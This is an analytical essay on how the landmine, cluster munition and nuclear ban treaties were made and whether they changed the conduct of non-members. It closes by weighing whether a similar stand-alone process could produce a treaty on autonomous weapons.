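| Adoption | Oslo, 18 September 1997 | Dublin, 30 May 2008 | New York, 7 July 2017 |
| States that took part in the adoption | 89, without a vote | 107, without a vote | 124, of which 122 voted yes |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 | 22 January 2021 |
| Owners of the weapon that joined | Britain, France, Italy and others | Britain, France, Germany, Japan and others | None |

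### What the three efforts had in common

All three efforts followed a visible failure in a forum that works by consensus. This helped the organisers recruit cautious governments, which could say they had tried the official route first. Borrie writes that many states joined the cluster munitions process without enthusiasm, because they no longer believed the CCW could act and did not want to be blamed for doing nothing.

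The participants also selected themselves. States had to endorse a declaration before they could negotiate the mine and cluster munitions treaties. The nuclear talks were open to every UN member, but opponents boycotted them. Each conference could decide by a two-thirds majority, so a single participant could not block the others.

Both treaties set a simple rule. Parties to the mine treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, whereas the CCW's 1996 protocol had a long technical annex on which mines were acceptable. Under a total ban, anyone who finds a newly laid mine knows that someone has used a forbidden weapon, although not necessarily who. The ICRC therefore urged governments in 1997 not to let disputes over verification delay the ban, since states had largely respected earlier bans that had no inspectors. The cluster munitions rule was less simple, but the organisers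 reached it by starting from a general ban and requiring a justification for each exemption.

Deadlines also helped. Axworthy gave governments fourteen months, and the Oslo declaration of 2007 gave them under two years. Opponents can wait in the CCW, but when a conference can proceed without them, they have to act before the text is settled or lose their influence. Britain wanted to take part in 2007 partly for this reason.

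Organised campaigns supported both efforts. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and it grew to more than 1,400 groups in about 90 countries. It gave journalists a list of "good guy" governments during the CCW talks, and at least four states (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included campaigners in their Oslo delegations. The campaign against cluster munitions was smaller. It concentrated on ministers, the press and particular meetings, partly because Norway wanted to finish within two years.

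Finally, victims were visible in all three campaigns. Survivors of mines and cluster munitions spoke at the conferences, and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki supported the nuclear ban. Handicap International, which organised a group of cluster munition survivors, said that governments in Dublin changed their positions from day to day after meeting them. This is a campaigner's assessment, but an earlier failure supports it. Sweden and others proposed banning some cluster weapons in 1974, but the proposal failed. There was little public evidence then of what the weapons did to civilians, and governments found the eyewitness accounts easy to dismiss.

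These conditions help explain how a majority can make a treaty, but not why producers would join one. The nuclear campaign met almost all of these conditions but did not win over a single nuclear-armed state. In the mine and cluster munitions processes, some producers took part from early on, and their governments were open to argument about whether they needed the weapon.

### How scholars explain the treaties

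The political scientist Richard Price argues in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) that campaigners changed what governments regarded as their interests. They publicised the harm, built networks that could lobby many capitals at once, and connected mines to older rules, such as the protection of civilians and the ban on chemical weapons. They also made governments justify a weapon that few had questioned before.

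Kenneth Rutherford, who became a campaigner after losing his legs to a mine, divides the work into two stages. Campaigners first got governments to pay attention to mines, whose legality had been an obscure question until the early 1990s. They then persuaded governments to treat mines as a humanitarian matter and not just a military one, which gave foreign ministers, aid agencies and survivors as much right to speak as generals. Canada's foreign ministry, for example, brought campaigners into its delegations before its defence arguments had been settled.

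Rutherford shows that campaigners put the issue before governments, but he calls any claim that states signed for this reason hypothetical. Public opinion does not clearly explain which states signed either. He cites a 1996 Gallup poll that asked people in 21 countries whether their country should sign a ban. Support was 83 percent in Russia and 82 percent in India, neither of which signed, but only 58 percent in Japan, which did. Public opinion probably mattered less than whether organised groups could make a particular government face consequences for ignoring it.

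Adam Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* examines how pressure works on a state that refuses to join a ban. It describes how campaigners and American politicians drew US officials into a long debate about the harm that mines do. Once officials had expressed concern for the victims, they had to explain why their policy did not match that concern, and they tried to reduce the criticism by making gradual concessions. Scholars call this rhetorical entrapment. It requires a government that cares about appearing consistent and critics at home who can remind it of what it said.

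Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compares campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and finds that successful ones need governments that are unsure of their policy, a chance to redefine the issue, substantial resources and strategic partners. Governments' uncertainty may account for much of the difference between the cases. Several governments had begun to doubt the value of mines or cluster munitions before the negotiations started, whereas the nuclear-armed states and their allies had a settled policy of deterrence.

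Borrie warns against ranking such factors. The people he interviewed tended to credit their own work, such as lobbying or diplomacy. He also thinks chance events played a part, including the war in Lebanon and the British government's political troubles during the first week in Dublin. A senior diplomat from a state that owned cluster munitions told him the process had been "a hell of a gamble" and an example to avoid.

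Opposition from the great powers may even have helped recruit other states. Major users insisted that the CCW was more legitimate because they belonged to it. Borrie thinks this claim and the CCW's slow progress probably made developing countries more interested in the alternative. The absence of the largest states also left room for middle powers such as Canada and Norway to lead.

### The objection that states gave up weapons they did not need

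Realists, who explain treaties by states' security interests, argue that governments banned mines because mines had little military value, and that the states that still needed them stayed out. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Rutherford, who rejects it. By March 1999, 12 of the 17 states in the Middle East and North Africa and 21 of the 35 in Asia and the Pacific had not signed the mine treaty. In the Americas, where wars between states were unlikely, only two of 35 had not signed.

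The mine ban treaty let states keep anti-vehicle mines, even those fitted with anti-handling devices, and the cluster munitions treaty let them keep shells that seek out tanks. Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty also let NATO members give up the weapons while legally continuing to rely on an ally that kept them. Estonia and Finland, which border Russia and would have to repel an invasion on their own soil, did not join that treaty.

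Rutherford replies that low military value cannot explain why governments took up the question when they did. Armies had used mines for decades, and as late as 1994 every government regarded them as legal. Governments tend to keep a weapon of modest use unless someone gives them a reason to remove it. The objection fits cluster munitions less well than mines, since several states gave up stocks that they considered valuable and had to pay to replace.

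A weapon's value is also partly a matter of opinion, which campaigners can influence. Before Diana's trip to Angola, a British minister said a ban would sacrifice the effectiveness of the armed forces to "political correctness". Months later he announced that Britain would support one. In the United States, retired general Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly supported a ban that the Pentagon opposed. Where soldiers disagreed about a ban, campaigners could quote those who supported it.

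The realist objection is therefore right about the method's limits, though not about their cause. Campaigns persuaded governments to give up weapons they already partly doubted, but not weapons they believed protected them from a serious threat. Such judgements can change in either direction, and five states bordering Russia left the mine treaty after the invasion of Ukraine.

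## Whether states outside those treaties changed their conduct

The mine and cluster munition treaties bind only their members, but supporters claim the treaties also changed the conduct of states that never joined. That claim is true only if a non-member made, sold or used fewer of the banned weapons than it would have without the treaty.

A treaty could change the conduct of states outside it in several ways. Stigma can damage the reputation of a government that keeps the weapon, at home or among its partners. Manufacturers lose customers because treaty members can no longer buy the weapon from them. Allies that have joined may refuse to store or transport it, and investors may refuse to hold shares in the companies that make it.

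A non-member's not using a banned weapon proves little about whether the treaty changed its conduct, since most states are at peace most of the time. It would count against the treaty's influence if the state had stopped using the weapon before anyone campaigned for a ban, or because it had found something better. The strongest evidence against that influence would be a state returning to the weapon as soon as it had a use for it, because concern for its reputation would then have deterred it only while it had nothing to gain.

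### Production, trade and stockpiles

Most of the figures come from *Landmine Monitor* and *Cluster Munition Monitor*, annual reports by the campaigns for the two bans. The campaigns want the bans to succeed, but they do not seem to be hiding bad news, since their recent reports include a lot of it.

More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) still listed 12 producers, all outside the Mine Ban Treaty: Armenia, China, Cuba, India, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines. The other eight were listed because they had not ruled out future production.

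Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped producing anti-personnel mines without joining the treaty that bans them. They are the best evidence that the ban affected non-members, but the American case fits that claim poorly. The United States made its last anti-personnel mines in 1997, before the treaty was in force. The campaign for the ban may have influenced that decision, but the treaty's legal force could not have.

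Trade in mines shrank more than production did. At least nine non-members, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, formally banned exporting them. The treaty probably helped these bans last, because most possible customers had promised not to buy. The American ban lasted from 1992 until 2024, when the United States sent mines to Ukraine, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025).

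Members of the Ottawa Treaty have destroyed most of their landmines. Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which takes its figures from the latest *Landmine Monitor*. The Monitor's estimate of non-members' stocks also fell, from about 160 million mines in 1999 to fewer than 50 million two decades later. Much of that drop comes from a far lower estimate for China, so better information may explain the drop as well as destruction does.

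For cluster munitions, the division between members and non-members is sharper. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a summary of the latest *Cluster Munition Monitor*, lists 18 states that make the weapons or reserve the right to, none of which is a member. Another 18 have stopped making them, and all but Argentina joined the treaty. Researchers found signs of new production in nine states in the year to mid-2026: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea.

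Israel had earlier seemed to support the claim. The National (2026) reports that Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them. But in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks that members have destroyed | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions |
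| States still listed as producers | 12 (2025) | 18 (2026) |
| Of these, with signs of current production | 4 | 9 |
| Governments that used the weapon, by the 2026 reports | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |

### Use and casualties

In 2007 *Landmine Monitor* named only two governments that were laying anti-personnel mines, Myanmar and Russia. The 2026 edition names five, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine is the only one of the five that ever joined the treaty.

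No member of the cluster munition treaty has used the weapon since governments adopted the text in 2008. The five governments in the table are all outside the treaty. Investigators could not establish who used cluster munitions in northern Mali, a member state, in May 2026. Campaigners could not verify further allegations that Israel used them in Lebanon, that Israel or the United States used them in Iran, and that Pakistan used them in Afghanistan.

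Casualty counts rise and fall more with wars than with changes in law, so they are a weak measure of the treaties' success. The table gives the annual totals as the two reports first published them. The first column counts casualties from mines and other explosives left behind by war, including unexploded submunitions. The second counts casualties from cluster munitions, whether from attacks or from unexploded submunitions, so the columns overlap slightly.

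| Year | Mines and explosive remnants | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,073 | 360 |
| 2021 | 5,544 | 149 |
| 2022 | 4,710 | 1,172 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 219 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 314 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 1,063 |

Casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war fell to about 3,300 in 2013, the lowest annual total since counting began in 1999. These totals cover only recorded cases, so they cannot be compared with the rough estimates of the 1990s, which tried to include every victim. The totals also include casualties from homemade mines, which armed groups lay and which no treaty has done much to stop. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, the most since 2011, according to the demining charity MAG (2025).

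Wars in non-member states account for much of the harm. Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria, with 1,602, made up half of the 2025 total for mines and explosive remnants of war. Ukraine had at least 927 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties. These figures are equally consistent with the treaties protecting people in member states and with states that expected to fight choosing not to join.

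Campaigners point to how governments talk about the weapons. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) noted that Israel and Cambodia, both non-members, protested when they believed an enemy had used cluster munitions against them. Israel's protest shows that the accusation has some force even between states outside the treaty. But three months later Israel signed a contract to make the weapons, so the stigma, though useful against an enemy, was too weak to affect Israel's own production.

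### The United States

The United States is the best test of the claim because it has allies in both treaties, a Congress and press that can embarrass the government, and companies that depend on foreign buyers. Its landmine policy has changed with almost every president.

| Date | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Stop using them outside Korea by 2003, and join the treaty by 2006 if substitutes are ready |
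| 2004 | Bush | Do not join; give up mines that stay live indefinitely, but keep self-destructing ones for use anywhere |
| 2014 | Obama | Make and buy no more, and use none outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Let commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances |
| 2022 | Biden | Restore Obama's limits |
| November 2024 | Biden | Send mines to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Trump | Cancel the limit to Korea and order a new policy |

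American use of anti-personnel mines varied less than American policy did. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, the only known use was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, although Bush's policy and Trump's first one both allowed more. Campaigners credit the stigma attached to mines, but the record also fits a lack of military need. American troops in those years mostly attacked, patrolled and relied on air power, and an army on the move has little use for minefields.

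Cluster munitions are a more informative case, because the United States did use them, in Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, and Iraq in 2003. In July 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon ordered that from the end of 2018 its forces should use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded. Congress wrote a similar standard into export law. The Army then bought a rocket warhead that scatters tungsten fragments instead of submunitions, a design it would probably not have needed without the new rule. The timing and content of the Pentagon's order both suggest that the treaty influenced it.

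Allies' legal duties also affected American conduct. The United States removed its cluster munitions from British and Norwegian territory after both countries joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Germany, also a member, restricted the United States less, and some of the American cluster shells later sent to Ukraine apparently passed through it.

Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in August 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for sales. Its CBU-105 released 40 small warheads that each used sensors to search for a vehicle. The company had marketed the bomb as leaving few duds, but researchers found unexploded warheads in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia was using it. In May 2016 the Obama administration had suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia, and in June the House of Representatives had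 come within 12 votes of forbidding such deliveries.

Textron's exit is the clearest case of a producer in a non-member state giving up a banned weapon under outside pressure, but it has limits as evidence. The US Air Force had stopped buying the bomb years before, so the company depended on foreign customers whose purchases needed US government approval. Norway's state pension fund excluded Textron in 2009, but the company kept producing the bomb for another seven years, so exclusion by investors alone does not seem to have been enough.

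The Pentagon dropped its 2018 deadline in November 2017, as it returned to planning for war with large armies. In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine cluster munitions that failed the 1 percent standard, waiving the export law to do so. Ukraine was running out of ordinary artillery shells, and American factories could not make them fast enough. The United States made at least seven such transfers by October 2024, according to Particle News' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*. Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Spain restated their opposition but imposed no penalty.

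American policy has since moved further from the treaty. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the convention. Russia cast the only other vote against, and 138 states voted in favour. According to Handicap International's summary, the United States also seems to be planning to produce new cluster munitions. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions held by Türkiye. A Bulgarian company was to take part, although Bulgaria is a member of the treaty, which forbids it to help with transfers.

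Stigma and pressure from allies and Congress made cluster munitions inconvenient enough for the United States to replace while its forces had little need for them, but did not stop it from supplying them when Ukraine ran short of shells. The pressure still made the transfer harder, because Biden needed a waiver, took months to decide and had to defend the decision in public, which no president had to do for ordinary shells.

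### Studies of the treaties' effects

All 17 former makers of cluster munitions that joined the treaty have stopped making them. Of the 19 makers outside it, only Argentina has stopped. This gap of about 95 percentage points combines the effect of joining with the difference that would have existed anyway between states willing to join and states unwilling to. Belgium, for example, banned cluster munitions by national law in 2006, two years before the treaty existed, so its conduct should not be counted as an effect of the treaty.

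A treaty can look far more effective than it is if the states that join it were already more likely to comply, a problem statisticians call selection. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) is the standard demonstration. She studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for trade. Earlier research had found that states that accepted the rule complied with it much better than other states did. Von Stein's model also allowed for unobserved reasons for accepting the rule, and she found that the commitment had little independent effect.

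Selection does not always explain the whole difference between members and non-members. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for each state's general willingness to accept treaty commitments, which they estimated from the treaties it had joined. Unlike the mine and cluster munition treaties, however, that treaty has inspectors. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties in many fields and concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, apart from those on trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help.

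All of this work concerns the effect on members. The effect on non-members is harder to measure because every outsider has been exposed to the same treaty since the same date, which leaves no unaffected states for comparison. A researcher could instead compare weapons. Anti-vehicle mines do a similar job and no treaty bans them, so if outsiders had cut their use of anti-personnel mines but not of anti-vehicle mines, the ban would be a plausible cause. Another design would compare outsiders under more and less pressure. The United States and Israel, which have many partners inside the mine treaty, stopped making anti-personnel mines, while Myanmar and North Korea, which have few, laid them. But the United States and Israel also have much stronger air forces, which could explain the difference.

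Case studies such as Bower's on American policy can show that officials argued in the terms campaigners had set, but not what the United States would have done without the treaty. The evidence that the treaties influenced outsiders therefore comes much more from a few traceable decisions, such as Textron's exit and the removal of stocks from Britain and Norway, than from the totals.

### Ukraine and the withdrawals

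Russia, which joined neither treaty, has used both weapons on a large scale since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory may now be contaminated by mines and unexploded ordnance, according to Global Rift. Any restraint the treaties had encouraged in Moscow ended when it fought a war it considered important.

Ukraine never joined the cluster munition treaty, so it did not violate it by using those weapons. It did join the mine treaty, but Human Rights Watch documented its forces firing anti-personnel mines around the city of Izium in 2022. In late 2024 Ukraine requested and received American mines, which the treaty forbids members to acquire, and it now appears to make its own, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

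In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the mine ban treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal takes effect only after the war. The drafters included this rule to prevent members from leaving when mines became attractive. Ukraine could not lawfully leave during the war and was unwilling to comply, and the other members have found no way to make it comply.

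Lithuania became the first state to leave either treaty when its withdrawal from the cluster munition convention took effect on 6 March 2025, although it had reported owning none of the weapons. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia then left the mine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five cited worsening security in their region.

Poland now intends to buy nearly 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland will make one million from 2028, according to Norwegian People's Aid, a demining organisation cited in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Finland's order would roughly replace the mines it destroyed after joining in 2012. Poland's is about 14 times what it destroyed, and equals more than a quarter of all the mines that members have ever eliminated. Estonia, by contrast, said in 2025 that it had no plans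 to make, stockpile or use the mines. Its withdrawal was at first a signal to Russia and to its own public.

These five states were members, so their exits do not directly test the claim about outsiders. The exits are still relevant because they show the limits of stigma when a government believes it may be invaded. All five are European Union democracies with active press and campaign groups, yet they publicly chose a weapon they had once condemned.

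#### A general failure or a local one

The record of the mine treaty's other members suggests that the norm can hold even when a state feels threatened. Armed groups recently laid mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the latest report lists none of their governments as users. Armies fighting rebels used to lay mines routinely, as in Angola and Mozambique. Lebanon joined the treaty in 2026 during an armed conflict. Thailand and Cambodia, both members, fought each other in 2025, and investigators have not confirmed who laid new mines on their border.

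The other reading is that the norm fails in states that border Russia. In early 2025 eight members of the mine treaty bordered Russia. Within about a year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left, and Ukraine had declared the treaty suspended. Belarus, Russia's ally, had no reason to leave. Norway was the only one that felt threatened by Russia and kept to the treaty. It had led the campaigns for both treaties, and its short Arctic border is easier to defend than the Polish or Lithuanian plain.

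No member outside this region has left. But the second reading is too narrow. Realists point out that other states that feared invasion by a neighbour, such as South Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined. Finland and Poland were among the last in the European Union to join, in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed remote, and neither joined the cluster munition treaty. Few states expecting a land invasion were ever members. That selection makes members look well behaved, and it also hid this weakness, because for years the treaty was not tested in such a state.

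Governments seem to accept the mine ban, and mostly keep to it, unless they expect a stronger army to invade and do not think that army will respect the ban. Both conditions seem to matter. Members are barred from using mines even if an invader does, and Ukraine's foreign ministry complains that Russian mine use gives the aggressor an asymmetric advantage.

#### What supporters reply

Supporters of the treaty dispute that mines would help. Raymond Johansen, the head of Norwegian People's Aid, argues that anti-personnel mines have very limited value in modern war and hurt almost only civilians. *Landminen im Faktencheck* (Handicap International, 2026) rejects the idea that mines are a cheap and indispensable way to guard a border. Ukraine's 2023 offensive gives Johansen's military argument mixed support. Russian minefields slowed the offensive, but anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows,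 caused much of the delay. The anti-personnel mines around them served largely to stop soldiers from clearing a path.

A second reply is that the treaties work for states that remain members. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that no member has used cluster munitions since 2008, and members have destroyed every stockpile they reported, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026). The five states that left the mine treaty gave notice and waited the required six months, which suggests that they still considered themselves legally bound. This is a good defence of the treaties, but it doesn't cover the largest users and producers, which are not members.

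Campaigners also blame treaty members for staying silent. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, warned in 2025 of a wider domino effect and said that Lithuania's exit had already affected the mine treaty. Human Rights Watch wants members to condemn every new transfer and use, including by friendly states. Stigma does depend on someone being willing to condemn the weapons' use and transfer, and the members that objected to the American transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 mostly did so in general terms and did not pursue the matter. It is doubtful that stronger condemnation would have changed the American decision, given how badly Ukraine needed shells.

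Lower funding may damage the treaties as much as the withdrawals do. The United States froze its foreign assistance in early 2025, which disrupted clearance in several regions. Members cleared 388 square kilometres of mined land that year, 18 percent less than the year before.

### What the nuclear ban has changed so far

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021, and 74 states had joined by late 2025. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty is an unusually clear case for studying how a ban affects states outside it.

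Nuclear arsenals show no sign of a treaty effect. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 9,620 warheads in their military stockpiles at the start of 2021 and 9,614 at the start of 2025. China's stockpile grew from about 350 to at least 600 in that time. Russia has placed nuclear weapons in Belarus, and all nine states are modernising their forces.

The treaty drew opposition that an irrelevant agreement would not have drawn. In October 2020, shortly before it reached the fifty ratifications needed to enter into force, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified, calling their decision a strategic error and urging them to withdraw. None withdrew, and the Philippines, a US treaty ally, ratified a few months later.

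The influence of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is easier to find in diplomatic language than in conduct. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, its members condemned all nuclear threats, explicit or implicit. That November the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners attribute the wording to the Vienna meeting. But China and India had their own reasons to discourage Russian threats in 2022, and might have accepted similar language without the treaty.

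Interest among the allies of nuclear-armed states has declined. Belgium, Germany and Norway sent observers to the members' first two meetings but not to the third, in March 2025. By then NATO governments were discussing how to strengthen nuclear deterrence in Europe, and attending had become harder to explain at home. The members have begun work on helping victims of nuclear testing and cleaning up test sites, which they can do without the nuclear-armed states.

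## Whether the same method would work for autonomous weapons

Campaigners were calling for a stand-alone treaty on autonomous weapons by December 2021, when the Sixth Review Conference failed to open negotiations. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* quotes one of the organisation's advisers urging committed states to lead an outside process like those on mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which Bonnie Docherty wrote with students at Harvard Law School, makes the case at length. With what supporters have added since, it rests on six premises:

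1. The CCW will not produce binding rules on autonomous weapons in useful time.
2. Enough states would join a treaty made elsewhere.
3. The treaty can define what it bans.
4. Other states can notice breaches.
5. Condemnation would cost the producers something.
6. The treaty would change more than a weaker text that the producers accept.

A treaty would bind its members even if some of these premises were false. But it could restrain producers that don't join only if premises 2 to 5 hold, and it is the better choice only if premise 6 holds.

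Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, names three conditions in *Army of None* (2018) that help weapons bans last: people find the weapon horrible, armies do not find it very useful, and few states need to cooperate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists a clear line between permitted and forbidden weapons as another. Autonomous weapons are a harder case than mines on most of these points.

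| | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest for most armies in the 1990s, high for a state that fears invasion | High and growing, because jamming cannot stop a drone that needs no operator |
| Cost | About $3 to $30 each | From hundreds of dollars for a small drone to millions for a naval gun |
| Ease of copying | Needs a simple factory | Needs parts on general sale and software that anyone can copy |
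| Dual use | Almost none | Civilian drones use the same cameras, chips and recognition software |
| Victims | Survivors know what injured them | Survivors rarely know whether a person chose them |
| Evidence on the ground | The mine itself proves the breach | The wreck seldom shows who or what chose the target |

### Whether the CCW is exhausted

Løvold concluded in November 2026 that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now seek rules elsewhere. His account of the Review Conference's last night supports this conclusion. The majority first asked for a protocol, then offered a mix of binding and non-binding provisions with a presumption in favour of a protocol, and then dropped the presumption, but Russia still did not agree.

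Human Rights Watch had attributed the CCW's failures to four causes: the parties had no common purpose, decided by consensus, set no deadlines, and let some states obstruct campaigners' participation. Of these, only the lack of a deadline has changed, since the experts must now finish in 2028.

Many treaty supporters still want to stay in the CCW. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported in October that the seven states leading the push for a treaty had asked for a protocol inside the CCW. Some governments also told Human Rights Watch privately that starting a rival process might look like bad faith after years of asking the CCW to act. The organisation replied that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which does not rule out others, and that work could continue in both places, as it did on cluster munitions.

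The premise is probably true if the aim is a protocol that binds Russia and the United States. But the mine and cluster munition processes began when cautious governments could see that the official route had closed, and the same governments can point to a mandate until 2028 and say that it is still open. No government is known to have announced a rival conference in November 2026, as Norway did in 2006.

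States could negotiate a treaty without waiting for the experts' draft. Docherty told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). At that pace, talks that opened in January 2027 could produce a text by April 2028, while the experts were still drafting theirs.

### Who would join

The mine treaty needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, the cluster munition treaty 30 and the nuclear ban 50. Since 130 states already favour binding rules, a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably reach a similar threshold within a few years. Whether producers would join is much less certain.

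Human Rights Watch points out that more than half of the states with cluster munitions, and two thirds of the producers and users, took part in the Oslo process. A treaty process on autonomous weapons would probably start with a smaller share of such states. At the Review Conference, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report. Ukraine, China and Iran supported a protocol or were willing to consider one, but each would have had a veto over its contents. They would have no veto in a stand-alone process, so their openness in Geneva is weak evidence that they would attend one.

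Human Rights Watch argues that supporters should not be discouraged if producers stay away, because producers' absence from the nuclear talks removed opposition to an ambitious text. That did help the text, but producers who had no part in writing it can be influenced only from outside.

A stand-alone treaty would also admit countries that the CCW leaves out. More than 60 UN members are not parties to the convention, and on the last day of the Review Conference an Egyptian delegate shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members. Governments may doubt the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the UN, but the mine treaty, which was made that way, has 162 members, compared with the CCW's 128. The UN secretary-general is the depositary of the mine and cluster munition treaties and receives their members' reports.

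A General Assembly conference is open to every UN member and needs no rich host, which matters to small states. But opponents could attend and try to weaken the text, and in the nuclear talks, campaigners and the ICRC were excluded from the meetings that settled the final wording. An independent process can require states to make a pledge before they vote, and it has usually given campaigners almost the same standing as governments. Human Rights Watch accepts either, provided that the participants share an aim, can vote, and set themselves a deadline.

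The likely members are most of Latin America and Africa, the small island states, and a few European countries such as Austria and Ireland. This membership would resemble that of the nuclear ban more than that of the mine ban. But the new treaty could restrain its members more than the nuclear ban does, because many of them could afford autonomous drones and may want them within a decade, whereas few members of the nuclear ban would ever have built or bought a nuclear weapon.

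### Drawing the line

In May 2026, Mark Tsagas's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (The Conversation, 2026) still named the lack of a common definition as a main obstacle to regulation. The experts' agreement in September removed part of that obstacle, though how much is uncertain. EJIL: Talk!'s analysis of the agreement, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?".

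The remaining difficulty is that autonomy comes in degrees. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), there is no accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether an object is a fully autonomous weapon. A mine is classified the same way whoever lays it, but the same drone can wait for an operator's approval on one flight and act without it on the next.

The attack of 1 June 2025, when Ukraine sent 117 drones against air bases deep inside Russia, illustrates the difficulty. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, explains that people chose the targets but that a drone, once locked on, could keep tracking and strike after jamming had cut its radio link. According to the understanding that the experts' chair put on record in September 2026, a drone used this way falls outside the definition because the planners had picked the specific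 target. It would fall inside the definition if its software instead looked for any bomber on the airfield.

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave out much of what worries campaigners. The US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to press reports cited by the Guardian. If twenty officers shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The treaty would not cover this practice, because a person approves every target.

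One reply from supporters is to regulate the human role instead of the weapon. Docherty (2020), in a paper for Stop Killer Robots, divides meaningful human control into three kinds of component: the operator's decision (understanding the target and the setting), the technology (predictability and the ability to intervene), and the operation (limits on how long and over what area the weapon may search). This approach matches how the weapons work, but it produces the kind of detailed standard that made the CCW's mine protocol hard to enforce. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes fitting definitions to their purpose, so a treaty that both prohibits and regulates might need two definitions.

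The other reply is to ban outright only those weapons that attack people without an operator approving each target. Scharre considers such a ban more practical than one on all autonomous weapons, because weapons that target people are more repellent and less useful than weapons that target tanks or radars. The ban also has a precedent in the mine treaty, whose 162 members have given up anti-personnel mines. The ICRC treats these mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because nobody chooses the person who sets one off.

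Even governments that campaigned against cluster munitions would resist a general ban on weapons that find their own targets, since they exempted shells such as the SMArt 155 from the cluster munitions ban. A definition is therefore feasible for a narrow prohibition but doubtful for a broad one. The experts' draft does not include a narrow prohibition.

### Noticing a breach

When someone finds a newly laid mine, the main question is usually who laid it. When a drone strikes, investigators can often work out who launched it from the parts, the flight path and the location of the front, but they cannot easily tell whether a person chose the target. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, pointed out that a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in software.

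Nuclear arms control was easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons would be. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable physical measurement of a drone reveals what its software will do.

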